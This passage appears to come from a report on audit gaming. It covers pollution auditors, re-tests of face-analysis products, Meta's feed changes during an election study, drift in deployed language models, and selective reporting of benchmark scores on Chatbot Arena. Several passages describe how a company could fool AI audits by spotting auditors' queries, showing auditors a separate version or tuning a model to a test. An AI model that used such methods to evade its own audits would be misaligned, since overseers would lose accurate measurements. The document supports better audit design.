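A well-timed measurement is of little use if the auditor reports a false number. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, which gave the auditor a reason to keep the plant happy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of a different arrangement.

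For one group of plants, the trial assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The comparison group kept choosing and paying its own auditors.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher. Under the new one, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. This better reporting led plants to cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a false pass.

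This trial provides the strongest causal evidence of the four main studies because it assigned plants to the new arrangement at random. But it changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of who paid from the effect of the repeat measurements. A regulator that adopted only one of the changes might see a much smaller improvement. The results also come from a single state, where the auditors' false reports left much room for improvement.

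Assigning auditors at random may not keep them independent if the audited organisation can reward them in another way. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examines Chinese cities where outside firms run the air monitoring stations. The firm assigned to a city was unrelated to the city's economic or environmental characteristics, but air pollution dropped noticeably around the time that a city signed other contracts with the firm that ran its monitors. The paper's title gives its interpretation, that the city had captured its monitor. An auditor's independence can therefore depend on the consulting work it hopes to win later as well as on the audit fee.

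In the United States, local governments run many of the air monitors used to determine whether they comply with air quality standards. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, by Mu, Rubin and Zou, tested whether more than 1,300 monitors tended to shut down when these governments were warning the public about bad air. It found clusters of suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas, but not in most places. The method is useful because it looks for a pattern in the missing data. Monitors occasionally break, but one that tends to break on days when its operator expects high pollution is suspicious, even if each shutdown has an innocent explanation.

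### How far the comparison with AI goes

Organisations respond most when they are close to a threshold, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI audits. Zou, and independently Naylor and colleagues, found it in industries with little in common. A lender with an approval ratio of 0.88, just below Relman Colfax's threshold of 0.90, would therefore have more reason to adjust its system for the audit than a lender at 0.98, which would pass anyway. An auditor with a limited budget should look hardest at results that only just pass.

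The sizes of the effects don't carry over to AI audits. A factory has to idle its machines to cut pollution, and a bank has to close contracts or decline new business. An AI company can change an approval cut-off in software in minutes and reverse it just as quickly. It is therefore closer to a wood plant with spare capacity than to a power plant, and could easily produce a gap larger than 1.6%. But the ease of making such a change isn't evidence that companies make it, and retraining a model to be better at its task is still expensive.

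Software also allows audit-only changes, which were hardly possible in the other industries. A factory that cleans the air around a monitor also cleans the air that local residents breathe. A bank that reports fewer contracts on 31 December really has fewer on that day. Without falsifying a reading, these organisations could improve it only by improving what it measured, at least for a while. An AI company can improve its audit results without doing so. The pollution, bank and hospital studies therefore offer no estimate of how common audit-only changes are. More frequent measurement, the remedy with the best support in those industries, may not reveal them.

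An AI company may also learn about an audit sooner than a factory would. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes and allegedly used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma gave one of the same company's plants similar access, then withdrew it after an allegation that a company was adjusting its operations to stay below the limits. A company that runs an AI system on its own servers receives every query an auditor sends, so it doesn't have to ask a regulator for the data, though it may not know which queries are the auditor's.

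The hospital results are therefore only partly relevant to AI audits. An auditor who gives no notice but uses an account in its own name is like an unannounced hospital inspector, because the company can't prepare beforehand but can still respond during the test. An auditor whose queries look like those of ordinary users would also be hard to identify during the test, an advantage that no hospital inspector has. None of these studies measured the size of that advantage, and the Danish trial is a reason not to assume that withholding notice will by itself reveal much more.

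Software audits are easier to check than air pollution audits because auditors can store the software's answers and repeat the test. Nobody can resample the air from a past inspection, but a company can keep the exact model and settings that answered an audit, and a second team can send the same queries again. In Gujarat, technicians had to travel to a plant to check another auditor's work. Repeating a test of thousands of cases on an AI system may cost very little. Many models vary their answers to the same question, so the second team would often have to compare rates across many cases instead of individual answers.

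A repeat test of this kind checks the auditor much better than it checks the company. If a lender saves a version of its system that it showed only to the auditor, a second team that tests it will get the same reassuring result. Records of what ordinary applicants received would expose the deception, but usually only the lender has them.

The findings about auditor pay apply more directly to AI audits, because they concern the incentives of people who write reports, whatever they measure. An AI auditor who wants the company's next contract faces much the same temptation as a pollution auditor in Gujarat. How much changing auditors' pay would help is uncertain, partly because AI audits leave more room for judgement. A second technician can show that a chimney reading was false, but it is harder to show that an AI auditor chose easy questions or scored doubtful answers generously, particularly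 when two honest auditors might disagree. A checker would have to review those choices as well as repeat the measurements.

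## Deployed AI systems measured more than once

Comparing a system's answers at two dates can show that it has changed, but not what changed or whether the company acted because of the audit. Researchers have made such comparisons for face-analysis products, Facebook's news feed and language models that assess start-ups. They found changes each time, but needed evidence beyond their measurements to explain them.

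### Face-analysis products after Gender Shades

Gender Shades was an audit of software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii sold to software developers. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a fairly even mix of men and women and of lighter and darker skin. Other collections of faces were much less balanced. In one that researchers often used, 77% of the faces were male and 81% had lighter skin, according to *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), prepared for a hearing of the US Congress.

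The products made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but IBM's and Megvii's misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Error rates reached 47% among women with the darkest skin, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photographs on 21 August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested products from Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos, neither of which Gender Shades had covered. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

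| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Megvii | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Kairos | not tested | 6.6 | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 0.0 |
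| Amazon | not tested | 8.7 | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 0.0 |

The audit probably caused at least part of the improvement. All three companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the results, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced theirs.

Darker-skinned women gained the most in absolute terms, but this is weaker evidence of the audit's effect, because the products had made so few mistakes on lighter-skinned men that they could hardly improve there. IBM's error rate fell by about half for darker-skinned women but by nearly two-thirds overall, so the group at the centre of the audit benefited proportionally less than the others.

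The results for Amazon and Kairos show that the industry as a whole had not solved the problem by August 2018. They can't show how much the audited companies would have improved without the audit, because nobody had run this test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Amazon might have halved its error rate since then or made no progress. The audit had also affected Kairos to some degree, since its chief executive had responded to it in public.

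The re-test also used the same photographs as the original audit, so a company could have tuned its product to them. The researchers had not given the collection to any company or made it public, but their paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild it. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that a product might do well on these photographs and worse on others. Nobody has shown that any company did this tuning. The companies publicly credited their improvement to better training data, which should help with other faces too, but outsiders could not check this explanation because the companies did not say exactly what data they had used.

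A measured error rate can depend heavily on how the test is scored. IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas the researchers counted every answer. Both figures could be accurate. A developer who discards uncertain answers would see fewer mistakes, but would have no answer for some people. If IBM's figure had been the only one for 2018, a reader comparing it with the 34.7% from 2017 would have thought the error rate had fallen by about 90%, when it had fallen by about half under the same scoring rule.

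To find out whether the improvement was general, an auditor would need new photographs of a similar mix of people, and would ideally run both the old and new versions of a product on them. If the new version were ahead by as much as on the original photographs, the improvement would be general, but if it were hardly ahead, the company would have improved mainly on the original test. Outsiders can seldom compare the two versions because companies usually withdraw old ones, but they can at least test the current version on new photographs.

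In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested deployed facial analysis systems in October 2019 on photographs that the earlier audits had not used, and added new tasks. For gender, the gaps between groups were small for Microsoft and Amazon, which had both been audited before, but 19 percentage points for Clarifai, which had not. This suggests that the audited companies' gains extended to other photographs. For age, which the earlier audits had not measured, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of 29 points.

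The age results show that a good result on one task is a poor guide to another. This matters because police use face recognition to identify people, and a product that is better at telling men from women may still match an innocent person to a suspect's photograph. The results do not prove that the two companies repaired only what auditors had measured. Age may be harder to judge, and no earlier test shows whether the gaps in accuracy on age had been shrinking.

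Even a large, general improvement may leave a gap between groups. Buolamwini told Congress that the improved products still performed worst on women of colour, and that a gap of a few percentage points affects many people when a company analyses millions of faces. Nobody can now check how long IBM's repair lasted, because the company left the face-recognition market in 2020 and shut the service down.

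### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

Face-analysis companies changed their products after an audit. Meta changed Facebook's feed while researchers were in the middle of measuring it.

The measurement was part of a partnership between Meta and outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) took a sample of consenting users and randomly assigned some of them to a feed that listed the newest posts first. The others kept the usual feed, in which Meta's algorithm selects what to show. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

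People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Many readers took this as evidence that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation, or at least does not spread it.

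During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Staff called these changes "break-glass" measures. They probably reduced misinformation in the algorithmic feed below what it would have been at another time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the original paper had not reported the changes.

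Random assignment ensures that the two groups of users are alike on average, so a difference in what they see comes from the feeds. But it could not protect the experiment if the company changed one of the feeds halfway through. The experiment would then measure a mixture of the old and new feeds, which may not match the feed in an ordinary month.

To estimate the effect of the changes, Bagchi and colleagues examined about a year of data from a different Meta dataset, which recorded how often Facebook users viewed links to more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower from election day, 3 November 2020, to 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year they examined.

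A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's share was 59.1. If the emergency changes had reduced that share by 24% throughout the experiment, the share without them would have been

$$\frac{59.1}{0.76} \approx 78.$$

The algorithmic feed would then have contained about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 40.9% less.

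This probably overstates the correction, because the drop began only on election day. It overlapped with 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If users saw similar amounts of content each day and the 24% reduction applied only on those 51 days, the share without the changes would have been

$$\frac{59.1}{\frac{40}{91} + \frac{51}{91} \times 0.76} \approx 68,$$

which leaves a gap of about 32%. On either calculation the ordinary algorithm still shows less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed does, but the advantage is smaller than the published one.

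Both calculations assume that the emergency changes caused the whole drop. Users may also have turned to established news outlets around the election, which would have lowered the share of untrustworthy news without any change to the algorithm. But a surge of false stories about the election would have raised that share, in which case the effect of the changes must have been larger than 24%.

The calculations also combine two definitions of untrustworthy content. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news sources and got similar results with a second set of ratings. Guess and colleagues counted all posts from users with two or more reports against them. The emergency changes may have reduced one kind of content more than the other. They may also have reduced untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, for example by slowing the growth of new political groups,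 in which case the correction would be too large.

The public still lacks a full list of the changes and their dates. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, based on a leaked memo that Jackson had helped write for the congressional committee investigating the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. One measure reduced the distribution of posts that Meta's software classified as possible hate speech or incitement. A post classified with 60% confidence had its distribution reduced by 60%. Another measure targeted posts with keywords about voter fraud, and others reduced the reach of low-quality news publishers.

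Meta switched off several of these measures before the experiment ended. It dropped the voter-fraud measure on 30 November and the hate-speech measure in early December, then restored both after the attack on 6 January. The 24% figure is therefore an average over a period in which some measures were off for about five weeks, and their effect while they were on may have been larger. But if the share of untrustworthy news also stayed low in December, something else probably contributed to the drop.

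Guess and colleagues stand by their methods and results. Jackson reports that they also point to their warnings that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. This is a fair defence of the experiment, which did measure the effect of replacing the feed Meta was running at the time, but it is less convincing for the paper, because readers could not learn from a general warning about other algorithms that this one changed during the study. The journal Science, which had published the experiment, printed an editorial alongside the letter from Bagchi and colleagues but did not retract the paper.

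The dispute extends to other studies from the partnership. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a later critique of research that relies on social media companies, says that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. It argues that academics who depend on a company's data and classifications cannot give other researchers what they need to check the work. The partnership's independent observer had described the arrangement as "independence by permission".

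Nothing in this evidence shows that Meta made the changes to influence the research. It had another obvious reason to make them, because it expected false claims about the election. In audit terms, the measures Meta reversed were temporary changes. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could do the same thing deliberately if it knew researchers were studying it.

The original data could settle much of the disagreement. The experiment began 40 days before the election, so researchers with access could compare the two feeds before and after 3 November, and again after Meta switched off emergency measures. The measures mattered a lot if the gap was much smaller in October and jumped in November, but little if it was already about 40% in October. Outsiders can't do a similar analysis for later elections with the data that Bagchi and colleagues used, because as of September 2024 Meta had not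 updated it since 2022.

### The same model name a year later

Meta's emergency changes became public, but a language model's behaviour can change under the same name without any announcement. In an early example from 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between March and June in how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 handled mathematics, code and sensitive questions. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. Some behaviours change little between versions. Another team found that an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases in management decisions.

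Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined how changes to a deployed AI system affect a fairness audit. In the study, language models played the role of a venture capitalist. Each model received a short pitch for a start-up and a description of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied.

Each name suggested one of two genders and one of six origins, with three names for each combination, or 36 names in total. Each founder had attended either an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). This produced 216 founders. Facchini presented each of them 25 times, so testing one model once took 5,400 calls.

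Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025, six on 14 September 2026 and six again on 18 and 19 October 2026, making 248,400 calls over 13 months. In the October tests, each model assessed six different pitches. The main measure was how much more money the models gave to founders from elite universities. This preference was a useful test case because it was large and every model showed it. Facchini does not call it unfair, since an investor may have economic reasons to value such a degree.

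By September 2026, only one of the original four models was still available in the same way under the same name: a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a date in its name, which customers choose when they want a model that stays the same. Facchini had kept all the prompts, and they were identical in both years, so a change in the prompts could not explain a change in the answers.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.1. It gives each difference in standard deviations, to compare it with the normal spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

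| Difference in the amount invested | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university rather than another | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman rather than man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name rather than White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| University in China rather than the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain rather than the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

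The model gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more on average in 2025 and about €13,000 more in 2026. The advantage of a French name disappeared, and the disadvantage of a foreign university shrank. An organisation still relying on the 2025 audit in 2026 would have been right that the model favoured elite universities but wrong about much of the rest.

There is strong statistical evidence that the model's behaviour changed overall, but only weak evidence for a change in any single effect. Each test produced 5,400 answers but used only 36 names, six of them French. The model may respond to something about "Jean Martin" other than his being French, and asking about him 150 times does not show how it responds to other French founders. When Facchini accounted for the small number of names, no single effect had changed clearly enough to rule out chance. A joint test of all nine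 measured effects did find a change (p = 0.005), meaning that a difference this large would be rare if the model's behaviour had stayed the same.

The October test helps show how much the model varies anyway. Over five weeks, the preference for elite universities hardly moved. For that effect and several others, the change over the year was at least four times the change over the five weeks. For the effect of being a woman, the two changes were about the same size, so normal variation could explain both. But this is only one pair of tests five weeks apart, and a few more pairs might have shown that GPT-4.1 sometimes varies more.

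Facchini could not identify what caused the change. OpenAI may have altered the equipment, the safety filters or the default settings around an unchanged model, or it may have replaced the model behind the name. These changes would look the same to someone who sees only the answers. OpenAI's documentation says that the company changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect a model's answers, but it does not say that this happened to GPT-4.1 between the two tests. In 2025 Facchini's software did not save the model name returned with each answer, so the only evidence that GPT-4.1 gave those answers is the code that requested them.

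Another reason for caution is that Facchini settled the main hypotheses only after collecting the data from September 2025 and September 2026. Facchini had designed the 2025 test to study bias among founders, not change over time. Researchers who already know their results can easily find a theory to fit them, so Facchini describes these tests as a check on whether the data fit the theory, not as a confirmation of it. The risk is smaller for the question of whether the answers changed, because the nine effects follow from the original design. A study that set out its predictions first and then tested another model would be more convincing.

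### What happens when a successor takes over

Google and Mistral had retired two of the other three original models by 2026. The third, DeepSeek's, was no longer available through Together AI, the hosting company Facchini had used to access it. Customers of such models usually move to a newer one from the same company, so Facchini tested the successors, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

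All the models favoured founders from elite universities. The preference appeared in all 16 tests with the original pitch. In October, when six models each assessed six pitches, it was clear in 33 of the 36 combinations, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the preference depended heavily on the business being pitched. Mistral's model favoured elite founders 2.7 times as much for one pitch as for another. An auditor who used a single pitch could have been right about the direction of the bias but badly wrong about its size.

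The newer DeepSeek model shows how a bias can move to a part of the decision that an auditor isn't measuring. The older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and when it funded them, it gave them about €30,000 more. In the newer model, the difference in amount fell to about €9,000, but the difference in funding rates rose to 33 points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts given to funded founders would have reported that the gap had fallen by more than two-thirds. If rejected founders are counted as receiving nothing, the gap in average funding more than doubled, from about €31,000 to €75,000.

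Facchini cites a similar shift in ride-hailing. Researchers had documented discrimination when drivers accepted rides. After the platforms changed what drivers could see about a request, other researchers no longer found it at that stage, but found it when drivers cancelled rides they had accepted.

The choice of unit can also reverse a conclusion. For Mistral, the gap between founders from elite and other universities fell from about €24,000 with the older model to €20,000 with the newer one, a change small enough to be chance. Measured in standard deviations, the gap rose from 0.23 to 0.51. The newer model's investments varied much less, so a similar gap in euros was a larger share of the normal spread. An auditor who reported only standard deviations could have concluded that the bias had doubled, although a founder would care about the gap in euros.

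Only OpenAI's old and new models were tested on the same day. For the others, the tests were a year apart, so the difference between them may include drift as well as the effect of the replacement. In September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol gave founders from elite universities about €25,000 more than others, nearly twice as much as GPT-4.1 did. After correction for the number of comparisons, this difference could still have been due to chance. Five weeks later, the newer model's gap had fallen to about €12,000, slightly less than GPT-4.1's. An auditor comparing the two models in September would have concluded that the upgrade had made the bias much worse, but would have found no real difference in October.

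GPT-5.6 Sol's preference also changed a lot within the September test, from 0.27 standard deviations in the first half to 0.42 in the second. Facchini therefore treats the later fall as instability, not as evidence that OpenAI changed the model. Claude Fable 5.1's gap grew instead, almost doubling in five weeks from about €37,000 to €71,000, and this change did pass the stricter statistical test. The settings and the model name had stayed the same. But Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, so even a change this large may be common for Claude Fable 5.1.

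Repeating the test several times at each date helps distinguish a lasting change from short-term variation. A gap of €13,000 is strong evidence of change if the same model's gap was always within €1,000 of €25,000 a year earlier, but no evidence if it was €25,000, €12,000 and €19,000 on three days in the same week. Facchini suggests that future researchers alternate between models instead of finishing one before starting the next, put the pitches in random order and record any technical identifier that the company sends with the model's answers. Researchers have also developed statistical tests to detect whether a company has swapped one model for another.

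### How much warning companies give

Facchini also examined what the model companies tell their customers about changes, using 43 passages from the documentation and contracts of the five developers and Together AI as they stood on 29 October 2026. One person classified the passages with help from a language model, and nobody checked the classification independently, although Facchini published the list with its sources.

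| Company | Minimum notice it promises before retiring a standard model | Notice it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for the model in the 2025 test |
| Anthropic | 60 days | None needed yet for Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found for DeepSeek's model |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months for the model in the 2025 test |

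In both cases where Facchini could compare a promise with what happened, the company gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or legal compliance, but the company did not cite either reason. Two cases are too few to show that this is usual. The promises are also weak because they appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

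An employer in New York City may rely on a bias audit of hiring software for a year. Even if the companies had kept their promises, a customer could not have counted on using the same model for that long after an audit. Six months is enough time to arrange a new audit, but two weeks may not be.

These periods apply when a company retires a model, which happens on a set date and is usually announced. Companies tell customers much less about changes to a model that remains available. Four of the six companies offer fixed versions, but only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model itself will not change. Its promise does not cover the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings, any of which can affect the answers. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic added a new safety filter to Claude Fable 5 without changing the model itself.

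Sometimes a company sends customers to a different model under the old name. On 8 October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its public change log, but according to Facchini, nothing in the answers indicated the change. A lender that had audited the older model in September and didn't read the log would have kept citing that audit for a model it no longer used. The preference for elite universities was 0.41 standard deviations in a September test of the older model and 0.61 in an October test of the newer one.

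Facchini calls this "product drift" and uses "version drift" only for changes around a model that stays the same. The distinction helps show who did what, but a customer often cannot tell which has happened, and the lender's audit is out of date in both cases.

Facchini recommends that companies state in every answer which model produced it, and that customers treat any announced change as a reason to audit again. These measures would have revealed Google's switch but not the change in Claude Fable 5.1, which returned the same model name in September and October. A customer has to keep the original test and run it regularly to notice a change like that. An organisation that runs a downloadable model on its own servers has an easier task, because nobody else can change the model and the old version remains available for comparison.

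## AI models tuned or selected for public benchmarks and pre-release tests

A test score can become outdated when a company later changes the model, but it can also be too high when first published. A developer preparing a release usually has several candidate versions of a model, and may test them all privately and publish only the best result. That result tends to overstate the model's ability, even if the developer releases the exact version that earned it.

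### Why the best of many scores is too high

Every score depends partly on luck, because a different batch of questions or votes would have produced a slightly different result. A developer that publishes the highest of ten scores will usually have picked a version whose score was raised by luck, much as a lender that draws ten samples of its applicants can submit one with an unusually small gap.

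Suppose ten versions all have a true level of 1,200 points, and the test measures each with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. Most of the scores will fall between 1,190 and 1,210, but the highest will be about 1,215 on average. In general, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the error and $c_N$ the average of the highest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The best score then exceeds the true level by an average of

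$$\sigma\, c_N,$$

and $c_{10}$ is about 1.54. If the developer tested the winner again on new questions, it would score 1,200 on average, like the other nine.

The excess is smaller when the versions' errors are positively correlated. If all ten versions answer the same questions, an easy batch raises all ten scores and gives no version an advantage. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two versions, the average excess is $\sigma\, c_N \sqrt{1-\rho}$. The table gives this average in points for $\sigma = 10$.

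| Versions tested | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 15.4 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| 27 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 22.5 | 15.9 | 7.1 |

The first few versions add the most. The same arithmetic helps a lender that searches many models for one with a small approval gap.

In practice, the ten versions also differ in quality. Suppose their true levels vary with a standard deviation of 10 points around 1,200. The highest score will then average about 1,222, and the version that earns it will have a true level of about 1,211, so half of its lead over the average is real. Developers therefore have a good reason to test many versions and release the winner, but it is a mistake to treat the winning score as an estimate of that version's quality.

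### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of language models. A user types a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings. Users prefer a model with a 100-point lead over another about 64% of the time, but a 15-point lead lowers that to about 52%. Small leads can still be valuable. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

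In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested many private versions at once and published only the score they preferred. To count these versions, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons themselves and recorded the models' answers about their identity. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 in a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had 10 private versions, the start-up Reka had one, and university laboratories had none. Models sometimes name the wrong maker, so the counts may not be exact, but LMArena did not dispute them in its published reply.

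Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. This gave them an interest in the outcome, but it also let them test the leaderboard as participants. They began the study after noticing that Chatbot Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

In March 2025, researchers submitted the same model to LMArena twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The second gap is a better guide to what a developer could gain from testing several versions, because those versions would normally differ. It is also larger than luck alone would usually produce, so some of it probably reflects a real difference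 in how much users liked the two versions.

The size of the effect is harder to establish from the paper's simulations. The gain is about 100 points for 10 private versions in the paper's summary of findings, but about 50 points for 20 in its detailed description. If scores are independent and normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

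In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. The criticism is fair because the boost from picking the best score is proportional to that spread. LMArena's own estimate of the boost was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would imply a random error of about 5 points.

LMArena also dismissed the test with two identical copies because the margins of error around their scores, roughly 20 points either way, overlapped. But the researchers were arguing that a developer could gain several places by luck, not that the copies differed, and wide margins make this possible. If these are the usual 95% margins, the random error was about 10 points, and a developer who published the higher-scoring of two identical copies would gain nearly 6 points on average.

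LMArena's more persuasive argument is that the effect of luck shrinks as users keep voting after the release. Suppose a developer picks the best of ten versions after 2,000 votes on each, and its score is 15 points too high, as in the example above. If LMArena pools those votes with 2,000 new ones, the excess falls to about 8 points, and after 18,000 new votes it falls to 1.5. But the launch announcement and most of the press coverage come before the new votes.

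The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues described it as an unstated privilege for a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine models in 2025.

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. LMArena made the milder promise that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the winner's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. A developer who tested exactly ten would avoid the label, although in the table above ten versions produce about three-quarters as much excess as 27.

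Developers can also collect the requests that users send to private versions and train on them. Cohere collected 5.9% of the requests with one version on the leaderboard and 19.4% with three. To measure the effect of training on such data, the researchers trained models on different mixtures. As the share of Chatbot Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks.

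LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model, not people, to judge the answers. The researchers had used it because its rankings closely match those of Chatbot Arena. That match may not hold for a model trained on this kind of question, so the experiment cannot show how many places a developer would gain on Chatbot Arena itself. It does show that training on one test's data can double a score with little benefit elsewhere.

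### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

Outsiders cannot correct for luck from the published score alone, because companies do not disclose how many private versions they tested or how similar those versions were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore calculated how many private versions a company could have tested without undermining its published lead.

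Yang and Chen assumed that none of a developer's versions was truly better than a particular rival, then calculated how often the best-scoring version would still lead by at least the published margin. If that probability is below 5%, the claim that the developer has a better model stands. With a single version, the lead must be at least 1.64 times its standard error. With 27 versions whose leads vary independently, it must be at least about 2.9 times. Real versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the required lead is usually smaller. In the scenarios they examined, 27 similar versions required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

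The method was applied to 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average score on six fixed sets of questions. Of the 394 leads between neighbouring models, only three were large enough to support the ranking, even assuming nobody had tested hidden versions. Half were no more than 0.17 times their standard error. Hidden selection hardly matters for most neighbours because their order is already close to random. Of the three larger leads, the third-place model's was no longer large enough if its developer had tried three or more versions. Whether the first-place model's lead was large enough depended on how similar the hidden versions were.

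That similarity is easy to misjudge. In one family of five models, the correlation was about 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for a leaderboard-style average, which gave equal weight to a set of 14,042 questions and a set of 1,319. Scores on the smaller set vary much more by chance, so it accounted for 91% of the random error, and the models resembled each other less on it. An analyst who used 0.90 instead of 0.46 would underestimate the benefit of private testing by more than half. But when Yang and Chen assumed that chance affected the choice of subjects within the larger set instead of individual questions, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92.

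The method does not cover a developer who uses each score to decide how to build the next version. This is a natural way to develop a model, and it would make later versions fit the test better than earlier ones for reasons other than luck.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta advertised a score earned by a version of its AI model that it had not released, so the score did not describe a product that people could use.

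Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download, on 5 April. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, said "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena. That score put Maverick second. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* quotes the TechCrunch reporter Kyle Wiggers, who noticed that the ranked version seemed to differ from the one available to developers.

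LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. In a statement that Willison also reproduced, it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that this version ranked below several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

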